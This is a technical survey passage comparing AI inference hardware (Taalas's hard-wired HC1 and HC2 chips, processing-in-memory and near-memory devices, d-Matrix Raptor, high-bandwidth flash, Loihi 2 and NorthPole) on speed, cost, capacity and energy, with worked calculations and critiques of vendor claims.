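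Taalas also says that HC1 is 73 times as fast as an H200, which reaches about 230 tokens a second. This compares speeds for a single user, but a GPU serves many users at once. By the step-time formula from the first section, even the older H100 could give 50 users 230 tokens a second each, or 11,500 in total, if every conversation were 2,000 tokens long. HC1's total may be higher than the 17,000 tokens a second it gives one user, since one layer could process one user's token while another layer processes someone else's, but Taalas has not published a total. If 17,000 is the total, HC1 produces about one and a half times as much text as the H100 at its theoretical best.

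The Weekly Kaitchup gives a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens and calls HC1 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, which charged $0.10. This compares a production cost with a retail price, so it overstates the difference. The H100 in the example above would cost at least $0.063 per million tokens, about eight times as much as HC1. If HC1 is always busy and its owner writes it off over two years, $0.0075 per million tokens leaves about $7,200 to buy each card. That is a believable price for a card without HBM, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

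### What 3-bit weights do to the answers

Taalas fitted the model on one chip by rounding its weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. A 3-bit number can take only eight values. Bajic concedes "some quality degradations" compared with the model on a GPU, and The Weekly Kaitchup, whose author worked on the rounding, says it "clearly impacts model quality". Neither gives test scores. The speed comparisons are therefore between a degraded copy of the model and better copies, and heise online points out that the effect on tasks harder than chat is unknown.

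Other developers have rounded weights to three or four bits with little loss of quality, so the damage is not inevitable. Taalas chose its own 3-bit format before the industry had settled on standard ones, and its second-generation chip, HC2, uses standard 4-bit numbers. The Weekly Kaitchup predicts that the quality problem will be easy to fix. A GPU owner who dislikes a rounded model can load a better version, while an HC1 owner has to buy another chip.

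### Fifty chips for a trillion parameters

Each HC2 chip is meant to hold about 20 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE. A trillion-parameter model would then need 50 chips, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need 34. Holding the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would take about 1,000 Groq 3 chips. Hard-wiring therefore largely solves the capacity problem that makes SRAM machines so big.

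The chips would have to pass data to each other very quickly, though. The Weekly Kaitchup reports a simulation of R1 at about 12,000 tokens a second for one user and 7.6 cents per million tokens. At that speed, each token takes 83 microseconds. If it passes through 34 chips in turn, each chip has about 2.5 microseconds to receive the data, do its calculation and send on the result. Bajic lists the lack of high-speed connections among HC1's savings, and a large model would bring back some of that cost.

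The caches also have to be stored somewhere. AMD could keep them on its GPUs, as Nvidia does with its Groq racks, but it has not described how it would divide the work.

### AMD's purchase

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas on 6 August 2026 and completed the purchase on 17 November. Kosmo's *Drei Ingenieure aus Ex-Jugoslawien* (2026) gives the price as about $2.9 billion, based on AMD's quarterly report. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions AMD has not published, so the guaranteed part may be as low as $1.5 billion, about seven times the $219 million Taalas had raised from investors.

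AMD (2026) says it will add the technology to its accelerator roadmap and sell it in systems with its Instinct GPUs. AMD has not said which products will use it or when they will go on sale, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). Bajic had planned to put HC2 into service with a frontier model in the winter of 2026. The November reports on the purchase do not mention HC2 being in use, so it had probably not shipped by then.

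The analyst firm Futurum argues in *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) that AMD is also paying for the two-month design cycle, while AI agents are making it much cheaper to start a new chip design. On this view, the Llama chip itself matters little, and AMD would be buying a quick way to make chips for whichever models its customers want.

### How long a model has to stay useful

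The batching advantage of large GPU operators disappears with HC1, which has no reading of weights for users to share. The advantage of size returns in manufacturing, where Taalas pays for new masks and testing once per model and spreads the expense over every chip it makes. The chip is also worthless once nobody wants its model, whereas a GPU can move on to the next one. Both effects fit into one formula:

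cost per million tokens = ((set-up cost ÷ number of chips + price per chip) ÷ hours of useful life + electricity per hour) ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Taalas has not published its set-up cost. The table assumes $1 million per model for two new masks, engineering and testing. It also assumes $7,200 per card, five cents an hour for electricity and 17,000 tokens a second around the clock.

| Chips made | Useful for 7 weeks | Useful for 1 year | Useful for 2 years |
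|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.240 | $0.033 | $0.017 |
| 1,000 | $0.115 | $0.016 | $0.008 |
| 10,000 | $0.102 | $0.014 | $0.008 |

The H100 costs $0.063 for the same work. With 1,000 chips, HC1 becomes cheaper if the model stays in demand for about three months, and with 100 chips it takes about six. If customers use the chips only a fifth of the time, breaking even with 1,000 chips takes about 16 months. Even if setting up each new model cost $30 million, the total Taalas spent on its first product, 1,000 fully used chips would break even after a little over a year.

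The seven-week column is based on research by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found that the lead among AI models changed hands about every seven weeks from 2024 to mid-2026. A chip that takes two months to make would arrive after its model had lost the lead, and at seven weeks of use HC1 costs more than the GPU however many chips Taalas makes. Hard-wired chips therefore don't suit a business that always wants the best model.

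Many customers, however, do not need the best model. A model that can sort emails, pull names and dates out of documents or translate product descriptions well enough today can stay good enough for years. Llama 3.1 8B never led the field, yet Cerebras was still selling access to it in February 2026, 19 months after its release. A useful life of a year or two is quite plausible for small models, and on these assumptions HC1 would be several times cheaper than the GPU.

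Such customers may still switch when a new model of the same size gives better answers. A GPU owner can download it at once, while an HC1 owner has to weigh the improvement against the price of new chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*.

The economics are much worse for a trillion-parameter model. Each of its 50 chips holds a different part of the model and needs its own pair of masks, so at $1 million per chip design the set-up cost is $50 million. If the manufacturer sells 100 of these 50-chip sets, that adds $500,000 to each, more than the $360,000 the chips themselves would cost at HC1's assumed price. Customers also tend to pay for very large models because they are near the frontier, so the chips are less likely to stay useful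 for long.

### A model that software cannot patch

If a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous instructions, or that a certain phrasing gets around its refusals, the developer can train the model further and replace the weights on its servers. Correcting a hard-wired model requires new chips, which Taalas estimates take two months to make.

In the meantime the operator can load an adapter or filter requests and answers. An adapter can teach the model to refuse a kind of request, but it has less than 1% as many numbers as the matrix it corrects, and it takes up SRAM that the KV cache could use. The original weights also stay unchanged, so anyone who controls the machine can restore the old behaviour by removing the adapter. They can also load another one that weakens the refusals Meta trained into the model.

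An operator that keeps the chips in its own data centre can withdraw the model by switching them off, but a manufacturer that has sold them to others cannot recall it with a software update. This matters little for Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta published the weights and copies exist all over the world. It would matter more for a closed model. Its developer could keep control by never selling the chips, but retiring the model would then mean scrapping them. For 100 sets of the trillion-parameter machine, the chips and set-up would have cost up to $86 million, which would give the developer a reason to keep a flawed model in service.

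Fixed weights also have a safety advantage, because an intruder on the server cannot alter them. Safety test results therefore stay valid as long as the adapter and surrounding software stay the same. The operator would need to guard the adapter memory as carefully as other companies guard their weights.

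## Memory chips that also compute

Taalas puts each weight next to the circuit that multiplies by it, but the weight can never be changed. Memory manufacturers and several start-ups want an equally short path between weights and arithmetic, using memory that software can rewrite. Some put small processors on the memory chip. Others attach a separate processor chip directly to the memory. A more experimental approach multiplies in the memory cells by adding up electric currents. High-bandwidth flash does no arithmetic, but its developers are trying to solve the same problem, which is that faster memory holds less data.

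### Processors inside the DRAM

A DRAM chip consists of blocks of cells called banks, which can all read data at the same time. The banks share one connection to the outside, which can carry only a fraction of what they could read together. SK hynix (2023) puts a small processor beside each of the 16 banks in its Accelerator-in-Memory (AiM), a version of the GDDR6 memory used in ordinary graphics cards. To multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, the host computer spreads the matrix over the banks in advance and then sends in the list. Each bank reads its part of the matrix, its processor multiplies and adds, and only the sums leave the chip.

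Patel and Singh report that AiM can perform 1 TFLOPS of arithmetic and read 1 TB a second, or one operation per byte. Decode for a single user with 16-bit weights needs exactly that ratio. Adding a second user would double the arithmetic, which is already at the chip's limit, so batching would not raise throughput. The chip is therefore best suited to people who cannot fill a GPU's batch. Samsung's HBM-PIM puts processors inside high-bandwidth memory, where they can access data at 4.92 TB a second, compared with 1.23 TB a second through the external connection. UPMEM sells ordinary-looking memory modules with simple general-purpose processor cores beside the DRAM.

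The published results are for small models. Patel and Singh report that AiMX, SK hynix's accelerator built from AiM chips, generated about 330 tokens a second for one user with OPT-6.7B, an old Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters. At 16 bits that model takes up 13.4 GB, so an H100 could generate at most 250 tokens a second. Patel and Singh don't say how many cards AiMX needed, so the cost per token is unclear. They also report that an HBM2 system with processors in the memory generated 348 tokens a second on a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT model. That was 1.6 times as fast as Nvidia's older A100, but only for the parts of the work limited by memory speed.

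SK hynix executives claimed that AiMX handled data ten times faster than a GPU at a fifth of the power, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix tests new AI hardware on Meta’s generative AI model* (2023). If they meant the OPT-6.7B test, the GPU generated about 33 tokens a second. An A100 can read its memory fast enough to generate about 149, so they would be comparing AiMX with a GPU running well below the speed its memory allows.

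The larger difficulty is capacity. The prototype card that SK hynix (2024) described at the Hot Chips conference holds 16 GB, and a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would need nine of them for the weights alone. SK hynix (2023) had told the same conference a year earlier that large models require many AiM chips. The company doubled the card's memory to 32 GB and began to present it as an accelerator for attention. In one demonstration, it ran Llama 3 for several users on four AiMX cards and two H100s, with the AiMX cards handling attention, but it did not publish the speed.

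Attention is a sensible step to move into memory because batching does not reduce the reading of KV caches. Patel and Singh describe AttAcc, a research design not sold commercially, which runs only the attention step in HBM with built-in processors and leaves the rest to a GPU. It improved the performance of a 175-billion-parameter model by up to 2.81 times over a conventional system with the same memory capacity.

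### Pieces of 64 MB or 32 GB

Ma and Patterson call a design processing-in-memory only if the processor and memory are on the same die, and processing-near-memory if they are on separate dies close together. They estimate that processing-in-memory gets 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt, and processing-near-memory 2 to 5 times. They nevertheless recommend near-memory designs for data centres, mainly because those are easier to program.

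A processor inside a memory chip works on the data in its own bank, so the programmer has to cut the model into pieces of about 32 to 64 MB that seldom need one another's results. The 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits becomes 1,100 to 2,200 pieces, with each of its 80 layers spread over 14 to 28. For every token, the host has to send inputs to all the pieces of a layer, then collect and combine their partial sums before the next layer can start. Near-memory logic allows pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so the model needs only three to five pieces.

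Ma and Patterson also list manufacturing disadvantages. Logic made in a DRAM factory is slower and uses more power than logic from an ordinary chip factory, and it takes up space that could hold data. The modified memory has fewer suppliers and smaller production runs, which raises its price per gigabyte. The processors must also stay cool enough for the memory cells around them. To limit heat, *HPIM* (2025), a design tested only in simulation, runs its in-memory processors at no more than 400 MHz, about a fifth of a modern GPU's clock rate. Its four HBM stacks hold 96 GB, enough for models of around 30 billion parameters.

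These ratios describe whole classes of design, and the argument about software comes from Ma and Patterson's own experience at Google. Ma and Patterson are less sure about phones. A phone serves one user with a small model and a short context, and its battery makes low power more valuable. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 1.5 GB and splits into 24 to 47 pieces, a far more manageable number. The smaller workload also needs less arithmetic, which produces less heat. They therefore consider processors inside the memory plausible for phones, but don't choose between the designs.

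### Near-memory cards for very long conversations

Marvell's Structera A has 16 Arm processor cores and four channels of ordinary DDR5 memory, according to Ye, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ANOR*. It attaches to a server through CXL, a standard that lets a computer use memory on an expansion card as if it were its own. One device can have up to 4 TB, fifty times as much as an H100, but it reads only about 200 GB a second, a seventeenth of the H100's rate. Its memory is "near" in the sense that its processors can read at that full rate without sending the data to a GPU over an even slower link.

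Such cards became more useful when model developers adopted sparse attention. At each step, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens and picks perhaps 2,000 of them, and the model reads only their keys and values. The rest of the cache must stay in memory because the next step may need it. In *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention*, Ham, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that the technique cuts cache reads in three recent open models by a factor of 6.6 to 32 at a million tokens. A conversation of that length still occupies 78 to 137 GB. Sparse attention therefore makes storage more important than reading speed for the cache, as mixture-of-experts designs did for the models' weights.

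Marvell and SK hynix tested a card of this type with a version of Llama 3 8B that accepts very long prompts. At 16 bits, the cache for a million tokens takes about 137 GB, more than an H100 can hold. Reading the whole cache from the card would take 0.7 seconds per token, but the test used only 4% of it at each step, which cuts the time to about 27 milliseconds. The 32 GB prototype matched the GPU's throughput wherever the GPU had enough memory to run the task. The two companies' main claim, 5.5 times the throughput of one GPU, is a projection for a 512 GB card.

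Even with sparse attention, the card is slow. Ye and colleagues, several of whom work at SK hynix, modelled 64 simultaneous requests and found that the near-memory devices took nearly ten times as long as the GPU for the same attention work, leaving the GPU idle for most of that time. A model tends to select many of the same tokens at successive steps, so in their solution the GPU keeps a small store of recently selected entries and the card computes attention only for the missing ones. A store three times the size of one step's selection held over 90% of the entries the model needed.

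This arrangement doubled decode throughput compared with leaving most of the attention computation to the cards, averaged over Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. It was 2.3 times as fast as a system that fetches missing entries from the server's main memory. Ye and colleagues got these figures by combining measured GPU times with a simulation of the cards.

The designers of the older in-memory chips assumed that attention needs only a few operations per byte, but Ham and colleagues found that scanning the index in the three models takes between 4 and 128. A chip with AiM's ratio of one operation per byte, fixed before model designers changed attention, could use at most a quarter of its reading speed on the easiest of the three and less than 1% on the hardest. Ham and colleagues describe a device with programmable cores and LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. The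 device is still a proposal, but by their figures, adding it to a GPU system would give 2.09 to 6.13 times the throughput per watt of GPUs alone.

### Logic stacked on DRAM

HBM sits beside the processor, so data has to cross the edge of the chip, which has room for a limited number of connections. Stacking the processor and the memory face to face makes the whole surface available for connections. Ma and Patterson describe two kinds of stacked design. The more conservative kind puts the logic in the bottom layer of an HBM stack and provides the same bandwidth as HBM for a third to a half of the power. The other kind is a custom design with wider connections.

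The American start-up d-Matrix has the most developed custom design shown publicly, a chip called Raptor with a logic die on top of a DRAM die. d-Matrix's *Going Vertical* claims 20 TB a second per stack, ten times the rate of HBM4. According to ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a card holds 32 GB and reads about 100 TB a second. Moving a bit takes 0.37 picojoules, so the connection uses 296 watts at full speed. By d-Matrix's figures, HBM would need 1,920 watts to match that speed.

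Heat is the main engineering difficulty. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing the cell by rewriting the bit. A cell holds its charge for 32 milliseconds at 85°C but only 4 milliseconds at 105°C, the temperature at which Raptor must work, so the chip has to refresh its memory eight times as often. d-Matrix says it loses less than 1.4% of the bandwidth by combining refreshing with error correction.

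A rack of 72 cards holds 2.3 TB, which d-Matrix says is enough for Kimi K3, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, with a context of a million tokens. At 4 bits the weights would take about 1.5 TB, or the memory of 3,000 Groq 3 chips. HotHardware reports d-Matrix's figure of 785 tokens a second for each of 32 users, or about 25,000 in total, presumably for the whole rack. If each card cost as much per hour as a GPU in Nvidia's GB300 cabinet, about $2.65, a million output tokens would cost $2.11. That would be very cheap for such speed, but the hourly cost is a guess, and HotHardware treats the speeds as projections because d-Matrix has not given a live demonstration. Early chips seem to exist, since *TileDRAM* (2026) cites a conference paper from the same year called *Early Silicon of Raptor*.

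### Multiplying with currents

An analogue array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents from cells on the same output wire add up.

Suppose the matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), and the input is (1, 2). The answer should be 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 and 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. Let 10 microsiemens (µS) stand for a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts for an input of 1. The two output wires then carry:

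first current = 30 µS × 0.1 V + 10 µS × 0.2 V = 3 µA + 2 µA = 5 µA

second current = 20 µS × 0.1 V + 40 µS × 0.2 V = 2 µA + 8 µA = 10 µA

The array does four multiplications and two additions in one step, without moving any weights. To represent a negative weight, the chip subtracts the current from a second cell.

The cells' conductances change over time. If the 40 µS cell drifts to 36 µS, the second current falls to 9.2 µA, an error of 8%. The chip can correct drift that affects all cells equally by scaling the result, but cells drift at different rates, and each reading also includes some random noise. Digital memory avoids this because each cell only needs to be read as a one or a zero.

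A converter must then turn the current back into a digital number for the rest of the calculation. With steps of 1 µA, it would read the drifted 9.2 as 9. Larger arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication. A grid of 256 by 256 cells does 65,536 multiplications with 512 conversions, half of them at the inputs. But the sum of 256 products of 4-bit numbers can reach 57,600, which takes 16 bits to record exactly. An 8-bit converter has only 256 levels, so each step would cover about 225 units. Each additional bit multiplies the energy of a conversion by roughly two or more, so the designer has to choose between accuracy and the energy the array was supposed to save. Patel and Singh describe the same problem in optical chips, where converters and other interfaces use most of the energy and area.

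The 70-billion-parameter model would fill more than a million such grids, even with one cell per weight. The KV cache would have to be stored elsewhere, because setting a conductance precisely is too slow for data that changes with every token. Patel and Singh describe analogue in-memory computing as an early-stage technology, and their chapter on computing in memory gives language-model speeds only for digital designs.

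### High-bandwidth flash

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its data without power and stores far more per chip than DRAM, but ordinary flash cards read only about 4 GB a second. High-bandwidth flash stacks flash dies in the way HBM stacks DRAM. SanDisk proposed it, and SK hynix later joined the development. Ma and Patterson expect one stack to hold 512 GB and read 1,638 GB a second. A stack of HBM4 reads at the same speed but holds 48 GB.

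Dividing capacity by reading speed gives the time it takes to read each kind of memory in full. For a dense model that fills the memory, this is the shortest possible time per token.

| Memory | Capacity | Reading speed | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 chip, SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds |
| SK hynix AiM chip, read internally | 1 GB | 1 TB/s | 1 millisecond |
| d-Matrix Raptor card, claimed | 32 GB | 100 TB/s | 0.3 milliseconds |
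| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 29 milliseconds |
| High-bandwidth flash stack, expected | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Marvell Structera A | 4,000 GB | 0.2 TB/s | 20 seconds |

A dense trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would just fit in one flash stack but produce only three tokens a second for a single user. Large mixture-of-experts models would benefit much more. DeepSeek-R1 fits in one stack at 4 bits and reads about 18.5 GB per token, so the stack could supply up to 88 tokens a second. Each flash read has a delay of a few microseconds and fetches 4 kB, which is wasteful for small items, but an R1 expert is about 22 MB, so the delay matters little.

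The buyer would also need much less arithmetic hardware to hold the model. An H100 with one flash stack added to its own memory would have 1.7 TFLOPS per gigabyte instead of 12.4. Holding 512 GB in HBM4 takes eleven stacks, which together draw 440 watts, while Ma and Patterson estimate that the flash stack would draw less than 80. The saving depends on the price of the flash stack, which they don't give.

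Flash wears out when it is rewritten, so it suits weights, which stay the same as long as the operator keeps the model, but not a KV cache. Two H100s serving the 70-billion-parameter model to 68 users write up to 2,860 tokens a second, and each token adds 164 kB to a cache. At that rate they write 40 TB a day, enough to fill a 512 GB stack 79 times, and flash that survives 3,000 rewrites would wear out in less than six weeks. Ma and Patterson suggest also using flash for text that changes slowly, such as a search engine's copy of the web or a company's code, and keeping the caches in DRAM.

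### What a customer can buy

SK hynix says its product plans include a stacked-flash line called AI-N B. The equipment on sale is more modest and includes UPMEM's modules and Marvell's near-memory controller, which extends a GPU server rather than replacing it. AiMX has appeared mainly as a prototype, including the 32 GB card that SK hynix (2024) showed running Llama 3 70B.

Raptor's predecessor, Corsair, does its arithmetic in SRAM and has about 2 GB per card, according to ServeTheHome. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits would fill four cards, leaving no room for the conversation. Qualcomm plans a near-memory accelerator, the AI250, for 2027. Patel and Singh report Qualcomm's claim of a more than tenfold increase in effective memory bandwidth. They also report that its current card, the AI200, has 768 GB of LPDDR. That is enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, though the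 model would run more slowly than with HBM.

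## Intel's Loihi 2 and other neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips also keep memory next to arithmetic, and they save more energy because each part of the chip works only when a signal reaches it. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, introduced the term "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s. He had noticed that current through a transistor at very low voltage follows the same kind of curve as current through a nerve cell's membrane, and he built analogue circuits that imitated the retina and the inner ear. Most of today's large neuromorphic chips, including Intel's Loihi 2, are digital, so they avoid the drift and noise of analogue arrays.

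### Neurons that keep a running value

Loihi 2 is a research chip from 2021. Each of its 120 cores has its own SRAM, which holds the state of up to 8,192 units, called neurons, and the weights of their connections, called synapses. When a neuron's output is nonzero, its core sends a message to the cores that hold the neurons it connects to. Those cores look up the weight of each connection and update the receiving neurons. Cores that get no messages do almost no work. All the cores synchronise at the end of each time step.

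The best-known type of neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire, and *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives its equations. At each step, the neuron starts with the value it carried over from the previous step and adds the weight of each input that sent a signal. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a signal called a spike, and its value returns to zero. Otherwise, it carries over a fixed fraction of the total.

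Suppose the threshold is 1, the neuron carries half its value over to the next step, input A has a weight of 0.8 and input B has a weight of 0.6.

| Step | Signals | Value | Fires | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | no | 0.4 |
| 2 | none | 0.4 | no | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | no | 0.4 |
| 4 | A | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | none | 0 | no | 0 |

The signal from A makes the neuron fire in step 4 but not in step 1, because in step 4 the neuron still holds part of the earlier signals. An ordinary processor would multiply both inputs by their weights at every step, for a total of ten multiplications. The neuron reads three weights, does three additions and sends one message, and also makes a small update to its own value at each step.

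Loihi 2's messages can carry numbers of up to 32 bits instead of simple spikes. The language models that have run on the chip use these larger messages.

### How much work silent units save

A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about 1.05 million weights. If 90% of the inputs are zero, an event-driven chip reads only about 105,000 of them. If 10% are zero, it reads about 944,000, which saves little. Each message must also carry its destination, which a chip for dense arithmetic doesn't need, so a fully active network can run less efficiently on a neuromorphic chip than on an ordinary one.

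Nearly all the neurons in a language model are active. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that skipping zeros removed only 10% of the arithmetic in a 370-million-parameter model designed for efficiency. The paper calculates the figure for a whole model by weighting each layer's share of zeros by the layer's size. An earlier method set 93% of the inputs to one matrix in each block of the model to zero, but that matrix has only about 22% of the block's weights, and the method saved 25% of the arithmetic overall.

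GPUs gain little from the zeros in a model, even when there are many. They read memory in long continuous blocks and their cores work in lockstep, so skipping scattered zeros usually takes longer than processing them.

### A language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted the 370-million-parameter model from *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) to Intel's chip. The model uses no matrix multiplication. Abreu and colleagues describe their version as the first modern language-model design on neuromorphic hardware.

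The model's large weight matrices contain only −1, 0 and +1. For the inputs 5, 2 and 7 and the weights 1, 0 and −1, the chip calculates 5 − 7 = −2 without multiplying. About 35% of the weights are zero, and the chip skips them.

The model also replaces attention, the step that needs a KV cache, with a running state:

new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × new information

Here f is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token. It works like the leak in the spiking neuron, but it changes with the text. Each of the model's 24 blocks keeps 1,024 such numbers, or 24,576 in total, however long the conversation is.

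Abreu and colleagues rounded the model's numbers to suit the chip's whole-number arithmetic and put one block on each of 24 chips. They compared it with two conventional models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for robots and other devices. The ranges cover text lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| System | Writing, tokens/s | Writing, millijoules per token | Reading the prompt, tokens/s | Reading, millijoules per token |
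|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips, 370 million parameters | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Alireo, 400 million | 12.8–15.2 | 719–1,200 | 849–3,153 | 6.8–11.7 |
| Jetson, Qwen2, 500 million | 12.6–15.4 | 785–1,200 | 627–3,861 | 4.4–17.9 |

Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy per token. It drew more power, about 17 watts against 11, but used less energy because it finished sooner. For reading prompts, Abreu and colleagues claim at least twice the throughput, but at 8,000 tokens the lead over Qwen2 fell to 1.7 times, and Qwen2 used only a fifth more energy.

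The researchers call the Loihi 2 figures estimates, but according to their appendix they measured the energy of the 24 chips directly and calculated the speed from the measured time per step. The figures leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which would need seven more chips. The quality scores come from simulating the rounded model on a GPU, and the chip's output closely matched that simulation.

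Writing a token took about a hundred times as much energy as reading one. When the model writes for a single user, only one of the 24 chips works at a time, while the others draw idle power. The idle chips could process other users' tokens, as on Groq's machines, but Abreu and colleagues tested only one user. Serving more users doesn't help every neuromorphic chip. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which the chip used less energy than a GPU for one user, but its processing time grew in proportion to the number of users, and the GPU tended to be more efficient with larger batches.

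### The Jetson baseline and the model's quality

Abreu and colleagues chose the Jetson because it is a current device for the same kind of work, with a power limit of 15 watts. They could not run the MatMul-free model on it because the board does not support Triton, the GPU programming tool the model's code relies on. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the chip, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

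The Jetson was also running far below its limits. Qwen2 takes up about 1 GB at 16 bits and the Jetson can read at least 68 GB a second, so memory would allow at least 68 tokens a second, but it generated only 15. Abreu and colleagues' results for an H100 suggest a software problem. The H100 generated 23 tokens a second with a conventional model of 370 million parameters, about 0.5% of what its memory speed allows. That is only about 1.5 times the Jetson's speed, although the H100 reads memory some fifty times as fast. Better software, or 4-bit weights on the Jetson, might remove Loihi 2's lead in speed.

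Rounding the model for the chip did not lower its accuracy. It averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests, against 39.6% for the original. But Qwen2, which ran slower than the rounded model, scored 51.1%. Random guessing would score about 33%, since four of the tests offer four answers and two offer two. The model on Loihi 2 scored about 6 points above chance, and Qwen2 about 18.

Abreu and colleagues expect that Qwen2's training method would close most of this gap. Their view is supported by the 41.1% score of a conventional model that Zhu and colleagues trained in the same way as their own. The conventional design leads by 0.8 points at 370 million parameters, 1.8 at 1.3 billion and 0.8 at 2.7 billion, so these results don't clearly show that the lead narrows in larger models, as Zhu and colleagues write.

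### Three times the speed or four

Xu and colleagues cite a larger gain for a language model on Loihi 2, with four times the throughput of edge GPUs and a tenth of the energy use. They credit the gain to Zhu and colleagues, who added the Loihi 2 results to a later version of their 2024 paper. The model, chip and Jetson figures are the same as in Abreu and colleagues' paper.

The difference comes from how each group obtained the figure for the full system. Zhu and colleagues ran one block on one chip and calculated that 24 blocks would generate 71.3 tokens a second at 59 millijoules per token. Allowing for a slowdown of about 20% from communication between chips, they estimated 59.4 tokens a second at 70.8 millijoules per token. This is about four times the Jetson's speed of 15 tokens a second and a tenth of its energy use of 719 millijoules per token.

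The energy estimate assumes that one chip works while 23 idle, drawing 4.2 watts in total. Abreu and colleagues measured four times that power on the 24-chip system. Communication caused part of the slowdown, but neither paper fully explains the extra power. Abreu and colleagues expected further tuning to bring the system close to the single-chip estimate. As of August 2026, though, Richter and colleagues, two of whom worked on the higher estimate, still used 41.5 tokens a second and 405 millijoules as their baseline. A factor of three in speed and two in energy is therefore the better-supported claim.

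### Training models to send fewer signals

Richter and colleagues trained the 370-million-parameter model further so that more of its signals would be zero. They added a threshold before each matrix, adjusted it during training, and set any number closer to zero than the threshold to zero. The training also penalised non-zero signals. The most aggressive version skipped about 80% of the arithmetic in the 24 blocks, and its average score on four tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. A milder version skipped 70% and scored 41.2%.

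They project that the aggressive version would write 224 tokens a second on Loihi 2 at 75 millijoules each:

speed = 41.5 × (1 ÷ 0.20) × (1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67)) ≈ 222 tokens a second

The first factor reflects the 20% of the arithmetic that remains. The second comes from sending fewer messages between chips, assuming these messages take up a fifth of the time. Rounding accounts for the small difference from 224. Nobody has run this version on the chip, and the projection assumes that time and energy fall in exact proportion to the work.

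The paper's headline figure, 37 times the throughput of an edge GPU, is for reading 500-token prompts, the length at which Qwen2 did worst. At 8,000 tokens, the projected advantage falls to six times.

Xu and colleagues instead converted existing models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to spikes without retraining them. Each time step carries either a one (a spike) or a zero, so a number from 0 to 15 needs up to 15 steps. If neurons fire in half the steps, the chip does about 7.5 additions per weight instead of one multiplication. Allowing negative spikes roughly halves the number of steps, and trimming small values can reduce firing to a tenth of those steps, which leaves about 0.8 additions per weight.

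They claim their model uses up to 13 times less energy than the same kind of model in 4-bit arithmetic, with similar accuracy. But they don't list a run on a neuromorphic chip among their contributions, and they offer the model as guidance for designers of future chips, so the energy figures are probably calculated from the number of operations.

| Work | Model size | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
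| Abreu and colleagues (2025) | 370 million | Loihi 2, 24 chips |
| Richter and colleagues (2026) | 370 million and 2.7 billion | Not on a neuromorphic chip; Loihi 2 speed projected |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | 7 to 14 billion | No neuromorphic run reported |

### IBM's NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole chip has run larger language models, but it does not use spikes. It descends from TrueNorth, which IBM built with money from SyNAPSE, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Next Platform puts the funding at $150 million. TrueNorth had 4,096 cores, each with 256 spiking neurons and their connections. NorthPole keeps the brain-inspired layout, with memory spread among many small cores, but does ordinary matrix arithmetic with 2-, 4- or 8-bit numbers. It therefore runs dense models well, though it doesn't get the savings that spiking chips get from silent neurons. In practice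 it is closer to Groq's chips than to Loihi 2.

A NorthPole chip has 256 cores and 224 MB of on-chip memory, which has to hold the weights and the KV caches. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) reports that 16 cards running a 3-billion-parameter model generated 28,356 tokens a second across 28 users. Each user got a token in under a millisecond, and the cards together drew 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token.

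Modha, who leads IBM's NorthPole project, reports in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (2024) that the system is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a recent GPU at low latency. GPUs are least efficient in that setting, so the gap would be much smaller if the model generated text at an ordinary reading speed.

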